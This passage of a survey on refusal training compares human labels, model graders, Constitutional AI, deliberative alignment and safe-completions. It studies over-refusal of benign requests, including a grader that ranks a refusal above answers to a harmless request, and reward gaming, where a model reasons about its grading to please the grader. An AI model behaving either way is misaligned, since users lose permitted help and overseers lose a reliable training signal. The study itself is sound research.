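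Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these five rules to protect labellers' well-being. They suggest two other causes. Web searches often returned convincing support for replies that broke the rules, especially on medical and financial topics. Many of the people who compared replies had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke a rule. Someone asked only for the better answer to a medical question may well choose the one with the most advice, in which case the preference score favours replies that break the rule.

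The experiment did not measure over-refusal. A refusal usually breaks no safety rule, so training relies mainly on the preference score to discourage needless ones. The team measured preferences on ordinary factual questions, which provide little evidence about how the model handles boundary prompts.

Rules about single conversations also miss patterns across many of them. After RL, a model's score for relying on stereotypes in ambiguous questions about social groups rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (always following the stereotype). Much of the rise seems to have come from the model becoming less willing to say it did not know.

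### Comparing responses claim by claim

Developers can also make a comparison easier without changing the question. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a labelling interface that uses GPT-4 to split two long responses into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface fades the less relevant claims and draws links between similar ones. Labellers can still read the full responses and still choose the more helpful one.

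In the main study, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. The examples came from HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Participants matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Comparisons with DxHF took an average of 18 seconds longer. Among answers given with less than full certainty, the gain in agreement was 6.4 percentage points.

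As a rough comparison, if three labellers each matched the dataset 61.6% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would match it 67.1% of the time. One person using DxHF came close to that rate while taking 18 seconds longer.

These accuracy figures depend on the dataset's labels being right, but Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with those labels. The study also tested only helpfulness, using only ten tasks that needed no specialist knowledge. Shi and colleagues say the design is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. It would therefore help little in deciding whether a refusal to a distressed user is caring enough.

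A comparison made with DxHF, like any other comparison, doesn't record why the labeller chose one response over the other. If labellers also marked the claim that decided their choice, the developer would get a narrower label as well as an easier labelling task.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

The other kind of targeting starts from a large set of cheap labels and looks for the ones most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in a repeating cycle:

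1. **Label everything automatically.** A language model such as GPT-4o chooses the better response in every pair, following a short description of the task and criteria.
2. **Train a reward model on those labels.** It learns the patterns that most of the labels share.
3. **Rank the pairs by score gap.** The gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, while a gap near or below zero means that it doesn't.
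4. **Correct the doubtful labels.** The system automatically reverses labels with the most negative gaps. People label the pairs just above them in the ranking.
5. **Build a new training set.** It contains the human-labelled pairs, repeated four times to give them more weight, and the automatically labelled pairs with large gaps. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between.
6. **Train a new reward model and repeat from step 3.**

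Suppose GPT-4o correctly prefers a refusal in 95 of 100 pairs about burglary. The reward model will probably learn to score such refusals higher, so the other five pairs will tend to have small or negative gaps and end up near the bottom of the ranking.

The team ran the cycle on a random quarter of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs, or about 40,000. Each of the six rounds used human labels for 4% of that quarter, for a total of about 9,700 labels, or 6% of the full dataset. Accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised it by only about one point. The final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset, and a reward model trained on the result reached 91.8%.

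Finding the doubtful pairs was not enough by itself. In a test using initial labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy began at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 75.7% with no human labels and 75.8% with human labels but without the extra weight or the removal of doubtful pairs. The full method reached 87.7%. A few thousand corrections seem to have little effect if many wrong labels remain in the training set.

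Xu and colleagues next used the labels for DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge, preferred the trained model's response to the one from the SFT model it started from. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and the targeted human labels covered 7% of its pairs.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
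| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than training on the full set of human labels, which the team attributes to removing noisy and biased pairs. Its lead on HH-RLHF was a modest 2.4 points. Each test used 4,000 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 0.8 points per figure.

### Where RLTHF's "human" labels came from

An accuracy of 89.6% is surprisingly high for a dataset on which Anthropic's researchers and workers so often disagreed. It is that high because, according to the paper's appendix, the team changed many of the labels. They trained a reward model on all of HH-RLHF's original human labels, then reversed the 25% that disagreed with its predictions. For TL;DR they reversed 20%. Nobody labelled any new pairs for the experiment. The team treated the resulting labels as the truth throughout, including as the "human" corrections in RLTHF.

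The task was easier than it would be in practice because a reward model had already made the labels more consistent, and so easier for another reward model to learn. The 6% figure also leaves out the human work behind the cleaning, since the model that corrected the labels was trained on all 161,000 original choices. A developer without such a model would have only people's uncorrected answers. If those were often wrong, giving each one four times the weight would amplify the errors.

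The cleaning also affected the comparison with human labels. DPO won 51.0% of the time with the original labels and 55.7% after the reversals. Xu and colleagues argue that people make fewer mistakes when they have less to label, so a small, carefully labelled set might be closer to the cleaned labels than to the originals. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The advantage over random selection is better supported because both methods used the same cleaned labels.

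The study measured agreement with preferences and overall win rates, not refusal rates. HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons often favoured evasive replies, so a model that matches them more closely could refuse more safe requests.

Automatic reversals are especially risky for boundary prompts. Suppose most labels on prompts about theft favour refusals, but one label correctly favours a useful answer to the shopkeeper. The reward model might score the refusal at 1.5 and the answer at −1.0, a gap of −2.5. If the system reverses every label with a gap below −2, it will replace this correct label with a wrong one without human review. A developer working on refusals should send such pairs to people instead.

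### Dividing the work between people and models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to direct the work of language models. They built a set of reward models from 26 million preference pairs, selected from a collection of 40 million. In the first stage, people carefully labelled a trusted set of pairs, and the team tested the current reward model on it. The system retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and fewer for each pair the model confidently got right. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

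The team tested parts of this process in its first round. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering without them, at almost no extra cost.

The score also depended on what the labellers were given to work with. The starting reward model scored 71.0. The table shows the score after adding pairs that people had checked under each of three conditions.

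| What labellers had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with criteria written for that pair | 72.1 |
| The same, with a full protocol and tools such as web search | 74.2 |

The three groups of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may not be real. The largest gain is well above that, and suggests that choosing good examples is of limited use if people lack clear criteria and a way to check facts. These benchmarks mostly test general quality, so the gains might differ for refusals.

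Other systems assign each example to a model or a person before it is labelled. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels online shopping data under written rules. The system estimates whether a model's direct answer is good enough, whether longer reasoning would help, or whether both are likely to be unreliable. Examples in the last group can go to people, within a budget the developer sets. *CrowdAgent* (2025) splits the work among large language models, small models and people. The small models filter out labels that look wrong, and people label selected examples from those that remain.

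Routing like this assumes the person's answer will be right. *The Differential Reasoning Router* treats human review as the truth, but acknowledges that people can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules. Boundary prompts often involve such rules, so the examples that are hardest for models may also be the ones where one person's answer is least reliable.

### Sending experts the cases where models disagree

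If several language models apply the same instructions and reach different answers, the instructions may be unclear. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such cases to improve a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for labelling, on data from mathematics tutoring sessions. The codebook had 29 labels for what a tutor was doing, plus "none".

Six models from different developers labelled 6,595 statements by tutors. The team measured disagreement on each statement as

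D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. Applied to refusals, an even split among six models between "answer" and "refuse" would give 0.39, and an even split among "answer", "hard refusal" and "soft refusal" would give 0.61.

Two experts then gave feedback in three ways, and a language model used the feedback to revise the codebook. To test each version, the team had the same six models label 4,032 new statements with it, then compared the models' combined answers with the experts' labels.

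| Version of the codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% | None |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts checked the model's revisions | 52.0% to 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules | 55.2% to 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
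| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | Part of about 300 hours on the whole project |

The best method used only 120 labelled cases, 60 from each expert. The experts did not see the models' answers, so the answers could not influence them. The language model could turn the experts' reasons into general rules, whereas checking the wording it proposed hardly helped. For a refusal policy, this suggests that experts should decide how to handle a set of disputed boundary prompts and explain each decision before anyone edits the policy. Graders could then apply the revised rules to many more responses.

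The three hours do not include the time the experts needed to learn the task. They had already finished the six-month project, so they could state distinctions that had taken them months to work out. The study also had only two experts. Because no group labelled randomly chosen cases, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from selecting disputed cases and how much from asking experts for reasons.

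There is separate evidence that disagreement between models identifies hard cases. On 825 earlier statements, three models' majority answer was generally less accurate when the models disagreed more.

### Confident errors that models share

Selection fails when all the models are confidently wrong. If all six models label the shopkeeper's question as one to refuse, D is 0 and no expert sees it. RLTHF has the same weakness. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake on nearly every question of this kind, the reward model learns the mistake. The wrong labels then have large positive gaps, so the system keeps them as trustworthy.

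Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens when two models judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and both accept a fraction F, their disagreements reveal a fraction 1 − F/min(p₁, p₂) of the more accurate model's errors. Suppose the models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of them, and disagreements reveal 90% of the more accurate model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, both accept 2.3%, and disagreements reveal only 53%.

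The actual figure was lower. The researchers tested 15 models with downloadable weights on five datasets, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On average, disagreement exposed 39% or 43% of the better probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would miss the rest. The claims were about facts, sentiment and the meaning of texts, so the rate could differ for judgements about refusals.

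Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. With one type of probe, using different model families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The rest would occur even if the errors were independent, so choosing a more accurate second model can help more than choosing one from a different family.

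Better models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer and that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection.

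Asking one model the same question many times doesn't solve the problem either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 sampled answers to hard science and mathematics questions. In one set of science results, answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

A developer can find some shared errors without human labels by also asking the opposite question. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", each has made an error. On three of the datasets, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors shared by the models' written answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. The check misses errors when models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

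For refusals, the developer could ask separately whether the written policy requires an answer and whether it requires a refusal. If the policy allows only those two options, answering yes to both questions would reveal a mistake. If it also allows partial answers, the questions would have to be worded to cover them.

The most direct safeguard is for people to check a random sample of the labels on which the models agree. If 2% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. RLTHF includes a similar check, but on less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 40 pairs from a quarter of HH-RLHF. That is enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but at a 2% error rate, it would contain no errors almost half the time.

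The sample also has to include enough boundary prompts. If questions like the shopkeeper's make up 1% of a dataset, a random sample of 150 will contain only one or two. Sampling safe-looking and dangerous-looking prompts separately for each part of the written policy gives a much better chance of finding an error that every model makes on the same kind of request.

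## Replacing most human labels with written policies and model graders

A language model can apply a written policy to far more responses than people could label. Anthropic showed in 2022 that a model's judgements could replace all the human labels about harm in an assistant's training, and OpenAI later based its refusal training on a similar idea. People still write the policy, check the model that applies it, and settle the cases the policy leaves open.

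### How a policy becomes a training signal

A written policy can produce the same kinds of data that human labellers supply:

- **Demonstrations:** A model answers prompts with the policy in front of it. The developer then trains on those answers with the policy text removed.
- **Comparisons:** A grader reads a rule and two responses, and chooses the response that follows the rule better.
- **Scores:** A grader rates a single response against the policy, and RL raises the rating.

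Suppose the policy allows information that helps people prevent theft but forbids help with committing it. A grader can compare a useful list with a refusal as responses to the shopkeeper's question, then do the same for thousands of variations. If the developer later decides that the list should leave out some details, they can edit the policy and rerun the grader without anyone redoing the labels by hand.

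The policy's wording matters more when a model does the grading. A human labeller can ask the researchers what an unclear rule means, but a model grader applies its own interpretation, possibly to every prompt. Policy writers therefore need to test drafts on real cases.

Researchers check a grader by comparing its decisions with people's on a sample. Low agreement is a reason to look again, but it doesn't show which side is wrong. In a check of factual accuracy described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people and a grader agreed on 75% of claims. When researchers examined the disagreements, the grader tended to have caught more real errors than the people had.

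Experts also have to decide cases that the policy doesn't cover or leaves unclear. Their reasons can then improve the written rules, as in the tutoring study by He and colleagues.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. They wrote 16 short principles for revising its responses and 16 for comparing them. These principles and a few worked examples formed the "constitution".

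The first stage produced demonstrations:

1. **Respond.** The helpful model answered a prompt that someone had designed to provoke harm.
2. **Critique.** The same model read an instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer. The system picked the principle behind the instruction at random.
3. **Revise.** The model rewrote the answer to remove the harm.
4. **Repeat.** The model went through critique and revision four times, with a new random principle each time.
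5. **Train.** The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

One prompt was a request for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first recommended taking small items at a busy time of day. It then critiqued this answer as practical advice for committing a crime, and revised it to advise against stealing and suggest food banks and assistance programmes. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, even though many critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Large models revised almost as well without a critique, but the team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

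People had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated another 140,335 in the same style. With four revisions each, the 182,831 prompts yielded more than 730,000 demonstrations without anyone writing the answers.

### Comparisons made by a model

The second stage followed the usual sequence of comparisons, preference model and RL, but a model grader compared the responses for harm. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. The grader received the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and both responses, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. Under one principle, the better response was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

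The team kept the grader's probabilities instead of recording only its choice. If the grader gives response A a probability q, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by

log(q / (1 − q))

A probability of 0.7 leads to a gap of 0.85, and 0.99 leads to a gap of 4.6. These soft labels worked much better than treating every choice as certain.

In another version, the grader reasoned in writing before it chose. This improved its judgement, but it then gave almost every choice a probability near 0% or 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target difference between two responses' reward scores to at most 0.41.

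The final preference model in Constitutional AI learned from 182,831 of the grader's comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The method removed human labels for harmlessness but still depended on human labels for helpfulness and on people's attempts to provoke the model.

### The effect on evasiveness

Bai and colleagues report that the new model, unlike Anthropic's earlier assistant, was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections to harmful requests. Crowdworkers also judged it less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human feedback.

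This result doesn't show that a grader judges harm better than people do. The human labels for the comparison model came from Anthropic's earlier data, which favoured evasion, while the workers who evaluated the finished models were told to prefer the less evasive of two harmless responses. The two models' labels therefore differed both in the standard used and in who applied it. Labels from people following the new standard might also have produced a less evasive model.

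The evidence also comes mostly from prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. An assistant can explain its refusals well and still wrongly refuse the shopkeeper, and no test suite for over-refusal existed at the time.

With too much training, some models became harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added comforting stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses seemed to help.

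### General and specific principles

Varying the number of principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores in the original experiments, which raised the question of how specific a constitution needs to be. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared a specific constitution with a general one. The specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general one amounted to an instruction to do whatever was best for humanity.

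The preference model trained with specific principles was slightly better at recognising the traits they named than the one trained with a general principle. The general-principle model was better at detecting ordinary harmful content than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged the model trained by RL with the general principle almost as harmless and helpful as one trained with Anthropic's usual constitution. For many of the traits, only larger models could infer what the general principle implied.

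A general principle may therefore be enough to teach a model to avoid obvious harm, but it is much less useful for boundary prompts. "Do what's best for humanity" doesn't settle whether the shopkeeper should get a full list of methods, a list without details or only advice on prevention. The grader has to choose, and the developer may not know how it chose. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model, and they found that detailed principles gave finer control over specific harms.

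*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal interpretation, develops this concern. A model interprets a vague phrase using ideas from its training data, so the most common views in that data may shape the result. Developers may not notice the slant until people are using the model. A detailed policy reduces this risk, but someone has to write the details and keep them consistent.

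### Human and AI feedback on harmlessness

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RL from AI feedback versus RL from human feedback). They trained one reward model on the original human choices in Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, and another on choices that PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, made for the same data. They then ran RL against each reward model, starting from the same small model.

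Human evaluators rated each response as harmless or harmful, without comparing it with another.

| Training | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 64% |
| RL from human feedback | 76% |
| RL from AI feedback | 88% |

Training on AI feedback instead of human feedback halved the share of harmful responses, from 24% to 12%. On a separate helpfulness task, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the SFT model 63% of the time and the one trained on human feedback 64% of the time.

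The harmlessness result is hard to interpret for refusals because a needless refusal also counts as harmless. The human labels were also noisy, and Anthropic's own researchers had often disagreed with them. The experiment shows that AI labels can beat this set of human labels on harmlessness, but not that they teach a model which requests to refuse.

The team also trained on both kinds of label together and found no improvement over human feedback alone. They suggest that other ways of combining the two might work better.

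Language models, especially small ones, often favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues therefore had the grader judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. If the grader gives a refusal a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.65.

In a further experiment, the researchers dropped the reward model and had a language model score each new response directly during RL. The score is the average of the ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability that the grader gives to each:

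s = Σᵢ i × P(i)

If a grader gives a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 8, 0.3 to a rating of 7 and 0.2 to a rating of 3, the score is the weighted average, 6.7. Ordinary reward models become less accurate as the trained model changes, and direct scoring avoids this problem. It matched or beat the standard method on summaries and helpful dialogue, but the team did not test it on harmlessness.

### Deliberative alignment

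In Constitutional AI, the trained model never sees the principles. It learns from labels that a grader produced using them, so it has to infer the rules from examples, as it would with human labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which reason privately in a chain of thought before they answer.

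The training has four steps:

1. **Train for helpfulness.** OpenAI trains a reasoning model without any safety data.
2. **Generate demonstrations.** Each safety prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour. The model receives the prompt with the policy for that category and writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
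3. **Fine-tune without the policy.** OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer. To reproduce the reasoning, the model has to learn what the policy requires.
4. **Run RL.** The reward model that can read the policy scores new answers.

The third step resembles the context distillation Meta used for Llama 2, but the model learns to reproduce its reasoning about the rules as well as the final answer. This should help with boundary prompts, because the model can use its chain of thought to work out that the policy allows advice on prevention but forbids advice on avoiding capture.

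OpenAI says the method needs no human-labelled reasoning or answers. People write the policy, and models do the labelling. The company compared its o1 models with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 models were better at refusing harmful requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training) and at answering the safe prompts in XSTest.

Those results show that a model can improve on both measures at once. They don't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also differed from the other models in its ability to reason. A model that reasons before answering is more likely to recognize that "kill" refers to a computer program, regardless of how it was trained to refuse.

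### Safe-completions and the product reward

Deliberative alignment still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. The model learns three types of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which had been based on whether the user seemed to be asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the response would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not detailed instructions. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

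The demonstrations come from the same process as in deliberative alignment. The main change is in RL, where two reward models each give a response a score from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's interests indirectly through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is their product:

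reward = h × s

The table gives illustrative scores for three responses to a question about the most effective methods used by car thieves.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for defeating a car's security | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

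Multiplying the two scores keeps the reward low whenever either one is very low. Averaging them would give the dangerous answer 0.50, the refusal 0.55 and the overview 0.80. RL would still favour the overview, but by a smaller margin over the dangerous answer.

Multiplying the scores also means that a full answer can earn more than a refusal even when its safety score is somewhat too low. Suppose a full answer to the shopkeeper should get a safety score of 1 but gets 0.6. With a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward is 0.54, far more than the 0.10 for a bare refusal. The refusal would earn more only if the answer's safety score fell below 0.11. But a polite refusal with useful alternatives, if its helpfulness score is 0.5, would earn more whenever the answer's safety score fell below 0.56. The product therefore discourages curt over-refusals more strongly than friendly ones.

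The safety model can also score a dangerous answer too high. If it gives the answer 0.3 instead of 0.1, the answer's reward rises to 0.27, which is more than the bare refusal gets. This is less of a problem if the model being trained also writes partial answers, because those score higher than both. The demonstrations help here, since RL can reinforce a partial answer only if the model sometimes writes one.

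### Testing safe-completions

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. The rest of the training and the amount of safety training were the same. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four responses to each prompt with each version. A reasoning model graded each response for safety and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

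The results depended on what the prompt suggested about the user's intent:

- **Benign prompts:** Safety was similar, and helpfulness rose by a small but statistically significant amount.
- **Dual-use prompts:** These have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safe-completions improved safety and slightly increased helpfulness.
- **Malicious prompts:** Overall safety was similar, and helpfulness rose by more than one point.

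The large gain on malicious prompts makes sense given the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a response that offers safety advice scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. Replacing every bare refusal with safety advice would therefore raise the average by a full point without giving anyone the harmful information they asked for.

The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but the researchers think these extra failures were probably less serious. Across all three kinds of prompt, its unsafe responses tended to be less severe than the refusal-trained model's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that only looked risky, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The paper reports this as an average score, so the share of harmless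 prompts that the model refused is unclear.

Testing a model with a grader similar to those it learned from could hide errors the graders share. OpenAI therefore had three to five people review each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. This is better evidence than the automatic grades, although the reviewers' idea of safety may differ from the policy.

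These reviewers are the only human labellers the paper describes. Models wrote and filtered the demonstrations, and reward models supplied the scores for RL. The paper doesn't specify what data OpenAI used to train the reward models, so human labels could still have influenced the training through them.

### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

Published accounts of current models suggest that developers combine written policies with human feedback, but give little detail about the mix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that training after the initial stage aims at the values in the company's constitution, and that Anthropic pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its description of this work doesn't give the number of labels or specify whether workers' preferences affect refusals.

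OpenAI also describes its training data in general terms. It lists information from "human trainers and researchers" among the sources of GPT-5's training data, without saying how much of it concerns refusals. In the training data summary it published for GPT-6 Astra under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI mentions private third-party data covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". That description could include refusal labels, but it doesn't mention them.

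Lee and colleagues' study shows that Google researchers had a working method for AI feedback by 2024. But it was an experiment with PaLM 2 and isn't evidence of how Google trains Gemini to refuse.

The companies disclose more about results than about labels. Anthropic's recent models differ in both directions:

- **Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026):** Anthropic found very low over-refusal, but also some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt on its own website largely dealt with these.
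- **Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026):** In tests of coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.
- **Claude Opus 5 (July 2026):** Anthropic placed its over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. Some of its answers were longer and more detailed than was desirable where the aim was to reduce harm.
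- **Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026):** The model rarely over-refused, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, refused 0.23% of benign requests in Anthropic's test, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates leave little room for improvement on that test, but they don't carry over to harder prompts such as those in OR-Bench.

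OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users can get far more refusals than these results suggest, because companies also run separate classifiers that block requests in high-risk fields. When Claude Fable 5 came out, the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Testers on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, found that it refused about 35% of tasks. The system often passed refused requests to an older model to answer.

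Changing the classifiers can have a large effect without any change to the model's refusal training. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology. A developer who sees many over-refusals should find out which layer causes them before paying for new labels, because more comparisons won't help if a classifier is stopping the requests.

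### Biased graders

A model trained on a grader's judgements can inherit the grader's biases, including a bias towards refusal. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a study of models that use tools, a grader compared four responses to a benign request in pairs, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. A response based on the files available to the model came first with 2.5 points. A refusal came second with 2 points, ahead of two generic answers that ignored the files, even though the grader was instructed to prefer helpful responses in borderline cases.

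The remaining answers scored 1 and 0.5. If these were the only rewards, GRPO would give the refusal an advantage of about +0.6, so training would make refusing this harmless request more likely, even if the developer wanted to discourage needless refusals. The grader's choice is more understandable because the generic answers were poor.

Developers can partly correct a grader's biases. Bai and colleagues varied the principles and reworded those that encouraged overreaction, and Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the responses. These steps do not remove a bias that the grader shows under every wording and order. To find such a bias, people have to judge a sample of boundary prompts themselves.

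A model may also learn to satisfy the grader instead of the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where a model's chain of thought includes reasoning about how its answer will be graded or rewarded. Such a model might learn to word its refusals in ways that score well without getting better at recognising dangerous requests.

### Errors at scale

Different labellers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose 30% of them wrongly prefer a refusal to a useful answer for the shopkeeper. The Bradley-Terry gap still favours the answer by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If a single grader misreads the policy and gives the refusal a 90% probability every time, the gap favours the refusal by 2.2. If such prompts made up 1% of the comparisons in Constitutional AI, the grader would produce more than 1,800 wrong labels, and collecting more labels from it would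 not help.

People can also all make the same mistake, as Anthropic's workers did when their instructions led them to reward evasion. In either case, the error comes from the standard the labellers applied. Bai and colleagues argue that a written standard is easier to fix, because a developer can change a principle and generate new labels without collecting human feedback again, but someone still has to notice the error first.

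### Less human supervision

Bai and colleagues raise a related objection to their own method. If developers need less human feedback, they can release models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed, and those models may fail in ways nobody foresaw. Collecting comparisons is slow and expensive, but it requires people to read thousands of the model's responses, and they might notice something strange.

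They reply that they want to make human supervision more effective, not to remove it. Automation could also spare people the unpleasant work of provoking a model into harmful answers. The 2026 disclosures suggest that people still do this work, since Anthropic pays people to test its models and OpenAI uses human attacks in its evaluations.

They also argue that written principles make training more transparent. Anyone can read a short list of principles and object to one of them, while tens of thousands of comparisons are too many to read and summarise. This helps public debate about what models should refuse. However, a published policy shows only what the developer intended. To know how closely the training followed it, an outsider would also need the grader's instructions and its error rate on boundary prompts.

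## Human labels and written rules compared in one training pipeline

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on the same set of safety prompts, one version with human labels and the other with written rules applied by a grader. The human labels included both demonstrations for SFT and ratings for a reward model, so the results also show how much each stage added to over-refusal.

The scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models. The large model in the experiment was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the medium one used about 0.5% of the large one's training compute. OpenAI has since moved to safe-completions, and it describes its older standard safety tests as relatively saturated in the GPT-6 Astra system card. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including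 to train GPT-4o mini.

### The shared starting point

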